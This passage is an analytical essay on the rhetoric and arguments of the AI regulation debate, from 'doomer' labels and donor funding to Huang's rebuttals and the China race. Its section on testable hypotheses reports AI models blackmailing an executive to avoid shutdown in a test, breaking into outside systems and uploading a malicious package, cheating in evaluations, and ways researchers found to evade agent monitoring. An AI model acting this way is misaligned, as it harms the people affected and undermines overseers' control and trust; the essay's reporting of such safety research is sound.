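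The word "doomer" has been applied to Dario Amodei in both senses. In a July 2025 interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, the host said he had come "to fire back at those who call him a doomer". The host's list of recent events began with Amodei's forecast that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Amodei warns about both extinction and job losses, so the confusion is understandable in his case. But the evidence about extinction concerns what AI systems can do and whether people can control them, while the evidence about jobs consists of hiring, wages and layoffs. When one word covers both warnings, a weak argument for either can make a sound argument for the other seem foolish.

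The label then entered organised politics. When Leading the Future started in August 2025, its stated goals included countering "doomer" calls, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. That November, Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. Roytburg paraphrases him as saying that the distrust did not come from any threat AI posed to people's jobs or privacy. On this account, worry about jobs is a product of doomer propaganda, even in people who have never thought about extinction.

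By then, people could be called doomers for supporting a law, even if they had forecast nothing. A news report quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* describes policies that effective-altruist nonprofits champion and adds that "pro-AI forces" call these people doomers. In September 2026, Dragu asked in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm* whether the warnings were an excuse for "global control", which casts doomers as conspirators rather than pessimists.

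### "Luddite"

The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, largely because factory owners were using them to cut wages and replace skilled labour. "Luddite" is now used as an insult for someone who fears technology as such. SiliconANGLE (2023) used the word to summarise Andreessen's view that Luddites "come out of the woodwork" with every invention. The reporter chose the word, but it fits Andreessen's argument that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet all set off similar panics.

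The label would be accurate if safety advocates also opposed other new technologies or wanted no AI at all, but not if they oppose only one use of a technology or the pace of its development. Some do want to halt the most advanced systems. But Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, told Roytburg that technology and science had "drastically improved human well-being", and it has funded research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Calvin says he uses and gets value from OpenAI's products.

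Andreessen's list of past panics also leaves out warnings that turned out to be correct, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol, though he concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes. A complete list would show how often alarm about technology is mistaken, but it would not establish whether any particular warning is correct.

### "Cult"

Andreessen writes that AI risk "has developed into a cult". He takes a definition of millenarianism, the belief that a coming upheaval will transform society and leave a purified world to the faithful, and inserts AI terms in brackets. In his version, the upheaval is the arrival of AI, and the dramatic acts that believers think can save the world are bans or airstrikes on data centres.

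The comparison to religious prophecy does not show that a prediction is wrong. The same template fits people he agrees with, and his own essay predicts that AI will transform everything, perhaps in "a straight spiral up to a material utopia", if society lets developers proceed. It would also fit someone who correctly warned in 1938 that a world war was coming.

Calling the safety movement a cult is a testable claim, because cults typically have a controlling leader, punish dissent and make it hard to leave. The movement looks different from the outside. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, one of its sharpest critics, has mapped hundreds of separate organisations, and they disagree about basic matters. Some want a pause in AI development, while others fund research inside the companies developing it. Smaller groups within the movement could still be cultish, but showing that would require evidence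 about those groups.

Awesome Capital's *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists* (2026), a repost of a New York Post investigation, repeats the charge, describing a "cult-like movement" that has "embedded" more than 80 journalists in newsrooms. "Embedded" implies that the movement placed them there to carry its message. To prove that, the Post would need to show that the movement directed what they wrote, not just that it gave them grants or shared their beliefs. Adelstein joked in response that he would like to see a cult dedicated to "saving 50,000 lives a year".

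### Paid alarmists

Andreessen writes that AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers "are paid to be doomers". Many of them do earn a salary for studying dangers, as fire inspectors do, but the accusation also implies that they would say something else if nobody paid them.

One way to check whether safety advocates are sincere is to see whether people with the opposite financial interest say the same things. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. The letter is imperfect evidence of sincerity, because the signatories had kept their jobs and a slowdown that bound every company might not have hurt their own. Resignations are better evidence. Ilya Sutskever,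 a co-founder of OpenAI, left in May 2024 amid disputes over safety, and Jacob Coxon gave up a career in the industry. Andreessen's advice about builders who warn of danger is to "watch their actions, not their words", and by that test both men look sincere, though they could still be wrong.

Journalists have faced the same accusation. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* calls the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which gives grants to reporters, part of a "Billionaire-Backed AI Fear Factory". The Dossier also complains that the funded articles name the grant in a closing line that most readers skip. That line still discloses the funding, which is more than Build American AI's influencers told their audiences. Whether the grants distort coverage depends on whether the funded stories contain more errors or omissions than comparable unfunded ones.

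### Fronts for wealthy donors

The donor-network charge is the strongest of the five, because part of it is true. Weiss-Blatt traces more than $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI to a small circle of donors connected with effective altruism. They include the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which was "by far" the largest source. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement is "top down" rather than grassroots.

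Sacks went further and said that this "propaganda money" had created American distrust of AI. He cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides philanthropy, so the poll does not establish what caused the gap. Some of the money also paid for technical research at AI companies, not just publicity. If donors had manufactured the public's fears, people should mostly fear the same things as the donors. Adelstein says that they mostly do not, and that they worry about cheating, bias and job loss.

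Published totals depend heavily on what the author counts:

| Source | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss-Blatt, cited by Roytburg | More than $1bn | Work on existential risk from AI, all donors in the network |
| Longterm Wiki | About $336m | Moskovitz and Tuna's giving to AI safety |
| Bull Moose Project | $5.9bn spent, $37.8bn pledged | All giving by effective-altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic |

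Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* gives its $336 million as 12% of the couple's giving, but also puts that giving at more than $4 billion, which would make the share about 8%. Either way, most of their money went elsewhere. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that half of Coefficient's 2026 giving goes to global health.

Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* puts political giving by the whole network at more than $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion already spent. Yet the group's press release describes all the money, including the $37.8 billion that has not been spent, as support for "Democrats and left-wing causes".

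The donors are also less of a single bloc than they were. Tuna told Stanford PACS that Coefficient directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, across all its causes. A group that depends on a few rich people may still avoid conclusions they would dislike. Proving that donors dictate the message would require cases in which they withdrew money over a finding or rewrote a report.

Bull Moose Project also uses the phrase "backed by Anthropic", which is true of Public First Action. Citation Needed's *Public First* says that Anthropic "chiefly" funds the group's network, but the known figures do not support "chiefly". Anthropic's first gift was at most a quarter of what Public First Action had raised by the end of June 2026, and the second brought its share to no more than about 40%. Some of the undisclosed donors could be Anthropic's staff or investors, and the group could settle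 the question by naming them. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* urges the safety side to disclose its donors.

Safety groups' funding also creates a less familiar conflict of interest. According to Longterm Wiki, Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. Coefficient also finances Redwood Research, through a $36 million grant, and OpenAI brought in Redwood to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies therefore increasingly depends on those companies' market value. If so, the money gives safety groups a reason to go easy on the companies, which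 is the opposite of what Sacks alleges.

The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* makes a more specific charge of concealment. It says that two employees of the Center for AI Safety set up Humans First, a group aimed at conservatives, without advertising their jobs. If the founders hid their connection to the Center from the people they recruited, that was misleading, as was Melissa Strahle's advertisement, which did not say that Build American AI had paid for it. The Center has received more than $12 million from Coefficient, but this does not show that Coefficient paid for or planned Humans First.

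### When a motive is evidence

A speaker's motive matters most when listeners have to take the speaker's word, as with a company's unpublished safety tests or a campaigner's account of results that nobody else has seen. It matters much less once other people can check the claim. One test is to remove the speaker's name and see whether the argument loses any support. Adelstein's reply to Sacks passes this test. The fact that some wealthy people think a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it", as Adelstein says, but it isn't an argument for it either.

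Citing a motive can also change the subject. Leading the Future's spokesman brought up "dark money doomer groups" when commenting on Build American AI's payments to influencers. He named no group and identified no false claim, so readers could not check his statement. Even if every safety group hid its donors, that would not explain why Build American AI's videos did not name their sponsor.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

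In 2025, OpenAI used subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to find out who was behind its critics. During a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, one of its founders, the company's lawyers subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

A sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin of Encode with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Encode had three full-time employees and was campaigning for SB 53, which the legislature was still debating. It had also filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI. *OpenAI #15*, a commentary by thezvi that is hostile to the company, reprints the subpoena's nine requests and both sides' statements. Several requests concern Musk, including any money he had given to Encode.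 One asks for all of Encode's funding sources, and another for every document "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI".

Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, learned from his roommate on the evening of 19 August that he had been subpoenaed (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). His organisation had campaigned against OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit. He says the subpoena amounted to a demand for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee with whom he had discussed the plan.

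Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said Encode had quickly sided with Musk in court without fully disclosing its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind it. He called subpoenas a routine part of litigation and said that deputies often work as process servers and that the deputy in this case had phoned ahead. He also argued that lawyers normally start by requesting "all" documents, then narrow the request in negotiation.

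That explanation fits the questions about Musk but fits the request about SB 53 poorly, since Encode's private messages to legislators had no obvious bearing on Musk's lawsuit. Calvin's side objected to the request, and he says OpenAI never replied, so the narrowing Kwon described apparently did not happen. Kwon says Encode's lawyers refused to answer some requests, and his account and Calvin's could both be true.

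Calvin and Johnston deny ever taking money from Musk, and Kwon's statements include no evidence that they did. This does not prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate them. But a broad demand, whatever its purpose, can burden a tiny organisation, and Johnston said insurers later refused to cover the Midas Project because of the publicity.

### Labels for the industry

Safety advocates and watchdogs also use hostile labels, some no more careful than the industry's. In *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), the Tech Oversight Project accuses Build American AI of "laundering" industry talking points through influencers. "Dark money" is accurate, because the group does not name its donors, and "laundering" is a reasonable metaphor for paid messages that look independent. But the title also names OpenAI and Palantir as funders, which outsiders cannot know if the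 donors are secret. The known connection is that OpenAI's president and a Palantir co-founder, as individuals, support Leading the Future. According to Obsolete, OpenAI has said that it has "not provided funding or any other support" to either group.

That denial covers less than it seems to, because a company's president can promote its interests with his own money. Transformer also reports that Perplexity, a government contractor barred from spending on elections, gave Leading the Future $100,000 through Perplex AI, a technically separate entity.

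QuitGPT, a boycott campaign, claims in *Bleeding the Future* that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built Leading the Future "to buy elections". ChatGPT is a product and did not build a political committee. "Buy" implies that money decides the result, but according to Bot Mutiny, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October 2026. They spent far more in primaries, where money may matter more. QuitGPT also repeats an allegation that Leading the Future ran a fake account called "Jonathan Doomer" to make activists look violent. Payment or account records could prove this, but QuitGPT says only that the group "allegedly" did it.

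Demand Progress' *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026) is more exact about the donors, identifying them as co-founders of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. It also says that Leading the Future wants to "kill" AI safeguards, while the group says it wants a national framework. The group's positions on specific federal requirements would show which description is more accurate.

Public Citizen's *Money in Politics Reforms Have Never Been More Necessary* describes the crypto industry's election spending, which Leading the Future copied, as "moneyed corporate corruption". The charge needs evidence if it means that donations were traded for votes. If it means only that rich donors have too much influence, it is an objection to a legal system that safety groups also use.

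The Campaign Legal Center avoids taking sides by grouping OpenAI, Anthropic and their investors as "Big AI", a small group that it correctly says has a clear interest in how government regulates it. But the Center describes their combined $180 million as an effort to elect candidates, although Anthropic barred the use of its gifts for that purpose. The label also obscures that members of the group are paying for opposing campaigns.

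## How warnings of catastrophe are answered

Besides calling people doomers, which doesn't answer their warnings, opponents of AI regulation make arguments about the danger itself. Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay contains several. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made more in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown.

### "AI doesn't want"

In his a16z essay, Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a "category error". He argues that only living things have wants, because evolution primed them to fight for survival. He says AI is not alive and describes it as "math – code – computers" that people build, own and control. He concludes that AI cannot want to kill anyone and will no more come alive than a toaster will.

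This is a good reply to films in which a machine wakes up and turns on its makers, but safety researchers' warnings do not depend on a machine waking up. A chess program has no desire to win, yet it takes its opponent's queen because its programmers built it to find moves that lead to checkmate. A system can be dangerous if it is good at finding steps towards a result and its developers have specified the wrong result. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) recalls a case that Anthropic disclosed, in which a model blackmailed an executive over a supposed affair to avoid a shutdown. This was a test with an invented scenario, but a real executive would be in the same trouble whether or not the model had any desires.

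When Andreessen says that people control AI, he assumes the point the two sides dispute. People own the systems, but in 2026 AI agents still left their test environments and entered outside websites.

He is partly right, because evolution gave animals a drive to stay alive and dominate rivals, and software does not acquire that drive just by becoming intelligent. Safety advocates therefore have to show that training produces harmful tendencies, and how often it does.

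### "What is the testable hypothesis?"

Andreessen says people who warn of extinction from AI have not shown that the risk is real and cannot. He argues that a scientific claim must specify what would prove it wrong, and that theirs does not. He also asks how anyone would know that AI was entering a "danger zone". When he presses them, he says, they mostly answer, "You can't prove it won't happen!" He concludes that their position is unscientific and should not shape the law.

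Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction or nuclear war, but engineers can test whether a warhead works and whether an early-warning system gives false alarms. AI safety researchers similarly divide their claim into smaller questions. Bengio and colleagues' conditions for a loss of control are the capabilities, the tendency to use them harmfully and the opportunity, and each raises questions that a laboratory can investigate.

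To study capabilities, researchers measure the length of the tasks an agent can complete alone and test whether it can break into well-defended computers. To study tendencies, they look for agents that break rules to reach a goal, hide what they did, resist correction or behave better when they seem to recognise a test. They also attack a company's safeguards to see whether an agent could get past them.

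Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

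All of Bengio's conditions were present on a small scale, and human error created the opportunity. But the models were carrying out tasks people had given them, and Anthropic does not describe any attempt to gain power or prevent a shutdown. The incidents are good evidence that capable agents can cause serious accidents, but much weaker evidence about extinction, which would also require an agent to do damage on a vast scale and defeat every effort to stop it.

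In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), the evaluation group METR describes how two researchers spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to watch its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, but did not show that any agent had tried to. They also found that, when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models.

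A third, partly reassuring result comes from the security company Gray Swan, whose *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) measured how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. These rates contradict the prediction that the most capable models would always cheat most.

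Andreessen is therefore wrong that the warnings contain nothing to test, though his objection holds for the last step, the extrapolation from misbehaviour in today's systems to human extinction. Some pessimists also make their view impossible to refute by treating bad test results as confirmation and good ones as deception by the AI. They could avoid this by saying in advance what would reassure them, such as skilled attackers repeatedly failing to get past the monitoring. Optimists should likewise say what would worry them, since their claim that AI will stay under control is also a forecast.

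### "Moral panic"

Andreessen also uses his list of past panics, from electric lighting to the internet, to argue that the alarm about AI is probably exaggerated, because people's worst fears about those technologies did not come true.

The record of past alarms is a reasonable place to start before looking at any particular technology, but "probably exaggerated" is little comfort when the possible harm is extinction. If only one in 50 such alarms proved correct, the chance of disaster based on the record alone would be 2%, which no regulator would accept from a nuclear power station. The rate also depends on which technologies are counted. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses arguably resemble advanced AI more closely than radio does, and few people think alarm about them was foolish.

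A technology can turn out well partly because people took warnings about it seriously. Cars, which are on Andreessen's own list, still kill about 1.2 million people a year, according to the World Health Organization, but driving became much safer because worried people demanded seat belts, crash tests and licences.

The historical argument is a good reason to ask for evidence specific to AI, but the history of electric lighting adds little once that evidence exists.

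### The cost of delay

Andreessen expects AI to produce new medicines, among many other benefits. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". He reasons that advanced AI would prevent many deaths, and that regulation would kill people by delaying it.

This argument is better than the others because it can be made even if the danger is real. Its premises are plausible, but its conclusion leaves out the deaths that a delay might prevent, which a fair comparison has to count.

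Suppose that advanced AI would save 2 million lives a year and that a new law delays it by one year. During the delay, 2 million people die whom AI would have saved. Suppose also that researchers use the year to make AI safer, which permanently lowers the chance that it kills everyone. There are about 8.2 billion people, so the delay saves more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers that chance by more than about 0.024 percentage points (2 million divided by 8.2 billion). Lowering it by 0.1 points would save 8.2 million lives on average, while lowering it by 0.01 points would save only 820,000.

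| Lives that AI would save each year | Reduction in extinction risk that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 0.024 percentage points |
| 20 million | 0.24 percentage points |
| 60 million (roughly all deaths worldwide) | 0.73 percentage points |

This calculation depends on how much the delay would reduce the chance of extinction, not on the overall chance. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should still oppose a year's delay if they think it would not reduce that risk. If they instead put the risk at 1% and think a year of safety work would remove a tenth of it, they should support the delay if AI would save 2 million lives a year, but not if it would save 20 million.

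The calculation counts only people alive today, and including future generations would make the case for delay far stronger. But a delay could increase the risk if it held back careful developers and let careless ones overtake them.

The estimate of lives saved also needs care, because a pause in building stronger models would not stop doctors from using existing ones, and a new drug needs years of trials however quickly AI discovers it. Andreessen's argument proves that caution can do harm, but nobody has good enough estimates to show that the harm outweighs the benefits. Amodei accepts that delay is worth little by itself. "We must make wise use of the time we gain," he wrote, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*.

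### Amodei's call and Huang's reply

Amodei published that sentence on 12 September 2026, in an essay on his personal website. He called for an immediate slowdown and warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*). Jacob Coxon had quit Anthropic a few days earlier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported a voluntary slowdown (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*).

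In January, Amodei had warned against both "doomerism" and dismissing the risks, according to Semafor. His September essay departed from that position enough that Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, asked whether he was changing his doctrine. His warning about swarms also partly meets Andreessen's demand for a testable claim, because the six months end in March 2027. If what he warned of has not happened by then, that would not refute him, since he said only that it "could" happen, but it would be a reason to trust his timing less.

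Huang replied on 14 September at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. President Trump phoned while Huang was on stage, and Huang put him on speaker. Trump told the audience, "The robots will not be taking over," and called the whole thing "a hoax", according to *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026).

Huang was more careful than Trump. He rejected predictions of the end of the world as "not grounded in science", but praised Coxon's "great courage" and said warnings from whistleblowers deserved attention. According to Scribner, he also thought that any AI company that felt it was losing control should slow down or stop. That leaves the decision to the companies, and competition gives them a strong incentive to believe they are in control.

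Within a week, Huang told CBS News that predictions of AI destroying humanity in a few years were irresponsible and unscientific (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). He put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at "0%" and wanted governments to rely on existing laws (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*). Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, introduced the estimate without its date, as a 0% chance of "AI doomsday", and also quoted Huang's suggestion that the people giving the warnings had hidden motives.

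Huang's claim is much easier to defend for 2030 than for all time, but even for 2030, nobody can justify a probability of zero. A person who starts at exactly 0% can never revise that estimate, whatever the evidence, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. If Huang meant "extremely unlikely by 2030", many people who worry about later decades could agree with him.

Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, reported on 24 September that Huang had gone further on *The Ezra Klein Show*, saying that if laboratories insist nobody can control their products, "we have to shut the labs down". At about the same time, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning the United Nations about AI's risks to humanity. Huang may have meant his remark as a dare rather than a policy, but taken literally it would permit tougher action than many safety advocates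 have requested.

### "Not grounded on science"

Klein asked Huang about an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, that AI has a 10–20% chance of causing societal collapse. According to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), Huang answered that the figure was "not grounded on science", and that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific". He argued that a forecast deserves attention only if data or a tested theory supports it, and that the public should disregard Hinton's number because neither supports it.

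Huang is right about the number. Hinton himself told CNN in August that such estimates are a "wild guess", because there is too little evidence to calculate a probability. But for the same reason, 0% has no better basis than 10%, and governments have to decide what to do without a reliable figure. They often do this, for example when they plan for wars that have never happened.

Huang also said that the doomers' track record was "literally horrible". He had listed examples at the All-In Summit, according to the Chinese account *黄仁勋发声* (龙, 2026). They included forecasts that AI would replace radiologists within five years, write 90% of code within a year and eliminate half of entry-level jobs within months. He added that people had once thought the AI models GPT-2 and Llama 3 too dangerous to release.

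The radiology forecast did fail, and anyone who made it should be less confident about the next one. But most of Huang's examples concern jobs or the speed of progress. Only the claims about GPT-2 and Llama 3 concern dangerous systems, and neither was a forecast of extinction. Nobody could compile a fair record of extinction forecasts, because no one would be alive to record a correct one. Safety researchers' smaller predictions are a better test. They had long warned that AI agents would pursue goals in ways their developers did not intend, and the 2026 break-ins fit that warning.

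Huang also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then repeat the process. He said some people had weaponized the phrase to suggest that the technology would spiral out of control. He considers it ordinary engineering, because a company must test the result before releasing a product. But testing before release does not prevent harm during the tests themselves, as when the Claude models broke into outside systems.

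Not everyone at companies that dislike the warnings shares Huang's view. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Wang's statement is about "unconstrained" self-improvement, so he could still agree with Huang, who was describing a process with engineering controls. It is unclear whether those controls would keep working as the systems improved.

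Huang also called the predictions "hurtful," saying they could frighten young people out of going to college. If they do, forecasters should speak more carefully, but a frightening forecast can still be correct.

### The White House lunch and the new name

The opponents met on 29 September at a White House lunch that Trump held for technology executives. Huang and others questioned Amodei about his public warnings, and he replied that it was important to be honest. This account comes from *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026), which repeats a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed people familiar with the exchange.

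The executives had just agreed to sign a statement of safety principles, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had drafted it, and Huang had helped win over the AI laboratories. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) reports that leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed.

Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as a "morally binding" pact for self-regulation. A moral obligation carries no legal penalty. That suits Huang, who wants no new AI laws, but falls short of the heavier regulation that Amodei and Altman have supported. Their signatures show that the companies could agree publicly on principles, but are little evidence of whether they agree on the danger.

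The same day, Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications. Trump complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Politico, as quoted by Political Wire, described the order as an effort to rebrand AI "amid calls to rein in its development". Huang had led the push for the name and was already calling data centres "super intelligence factories".

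Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that would far surpass human abilities, and most consider it hypothetical. The order instead applies "Super Intelligence" to everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. As Giella quotes it, the law covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for goals that people set, which includes spam filters. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. That period ended in late November.

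The broad definition of superintelligence could confuse the debate about risk. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence, by which he means the extreme technology. If the word also covers spam filters, his proposal sounds like a ban on ordinary software. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said that Congress would reserve the term for systems that come close to the "high bar" of real superintelligence.

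The name has made little headway with the public. In a YouGov poll that Lawler cites, from the week of the order, 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence". The poll was too early to show whether months of official use would change people's minds. But in late November the CNN analyst Harry Enten said that "artificial intelligence" had led Google searches in all 50 states the previous month, according to EconoTimes' *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ Push Trails ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Searches* (2026). Searches measure habit better than approval, so this shows only that people were still used to the older term.

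The new name Trump and Huang had chosen could even backfire, because many voters already associated it with something they did not want. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October study in which more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

Giella found that in early December federal agencies were mostly complying but still often mixed the two terms. Half of the 12 projects in one Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Some AI companies told Lawler that they would use "SI" mainly when dealing with the government. Trump, who said that anyone still using the old term was "the enemy", had become a little less dismissive of the danger by 4 December, when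 he said the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

### Tobacco, oil and manufactured doubt

Many people think of cigarettes when an industry calls warnings about its product unscientific. In January 1954, American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. In it, they questioned the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer and promised more research. A tobacco executive described the strategy in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product." In 2006, a federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

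Oil companies used similar methods. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared forecasts that Exxon's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 with what happened later. Most of the forecasts were accurate, yet the company publicly emphasised the uncertainty of climate science.

The AI campaign resembles these in several ways. People who profit from AI are paying for some of the replies to warnings about it. They stress uncertainty and question the motives of the people giving the warnings, and many want regulation to wait. Trump comes closest to outright denial with the word "hoax", which implies that the danger is invented when the evidence only leaves it uncertain.

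The comparison with tobacco and oil companies fails on the most important point, the state of the evidence. Tobacco companies disputed strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and oil companies disputed physics that their own scientists had confirmed. There is no settled science of AI catastrophe to deny. Experts with no money at stake disagree about whether extinction is plausible, and nobody has observed a case to study. Much of the doubt is therefore real, and an investor who repeats it is not necessarily deceiving anyone.

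AI companies have also behaved differently from tobacco companies, which hid damaging findings and presented a united front. Anthropic published the account of its models' break-ins, and the heads of two leading AI companies have called for a slowdown. Even if AI companies profit from looking responsible or from making their products seem powerful, either motive would lead them to publicise the danger rather than hide it.

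The comparison with the tobacco industry does hold for narrower claims that researchers can check. A company would be behaving as the tobacco companies did if it denied that its models had entered outside systems when its own logs showed that they had, or if an executive dismissed catastrophic risk in public while privately accepting it. Courts and journalists used internal memos to prove that tobacco executives' public statements contradicted what they knew. No comparable documents have emerged from Nvidia, Meta or Andreessen Horowitz. Meta's most striking disagreement is public. Zuckerberg has largely dismissed talk of existential risk, while Wang, his chief AI officer, has published his fear of losing control.

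## Rivalry with China and the case for one national law

People who believe AI could cause a catastrophe may still oppose a safety law if they expect it to do more harm than good. Opponents of regulation most often argue that safeguards would slow American companies and let China win, and that fifty different state laws would make AI unworkable to develop. Neither argument depends on AI being safe, so evidence that AI is dangerous is not enough to refute either one.

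### The race with China

Industry advocates who cite rivalry with China argue that the United States and China are competing to build the most capable AI, and that the leader will gain military and economic power. They say the American lead is small, and that safety rules would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. The rules could therefore, in their view, hand the lead to an authoritarian government that would use it badly.

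Vice President J.D. Vance made part of this case in Paris in February 2025, when he warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". A month later, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Build American AI paid influencers to make a simpler version of the argument on social media.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, quotes both statements and asks whether dropping safeguards would deliver the promised security. Abiri says the argument depends on three assumptions: that a lead would last, that safeguards seriously slow companies down, and that a country becomes safer by racing ahead without them.

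On the first assumption, Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI found a longer gap in cybersecurity.

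Both sides can use these figures. A three-month lead is easy to lose, which is a reason to avoid delay, but if Chinese companies catch up every few months, there is little lasting advantage to protect. The disagreement is about whether a brief lead could become permanent, for example because the leader's AI began to speed up its own development. In that case, three months might decide the contest. Skipping safety tests would also be most dangerous then, because the systems would be changing faster than people could examine them.

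How much safeguards slow companies depends on the rule. Suppose American companies lead Chinese ones by 13 weeks and a law adds two weeks of testing before each release. If developers keep working on the next model during the tests, every American release comes two weeks late and the lead settles at 11 weeks. If the tests also delay work on the next model, the delays add up and the lead is gone by the seventh release. A duty to publish a safety plan would cause far less delay than either.

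Abiri goes further and says that good rules often speed up innovation, citing environmental standards that "created Tesla and BYD", two makers of electric cars. That gives the standards too much credit, since both companies also benefited from subsidies. The history of car regulation shows that an industry can survive strict rules, but it is not enough to estimate what a particular AI rule would cost.

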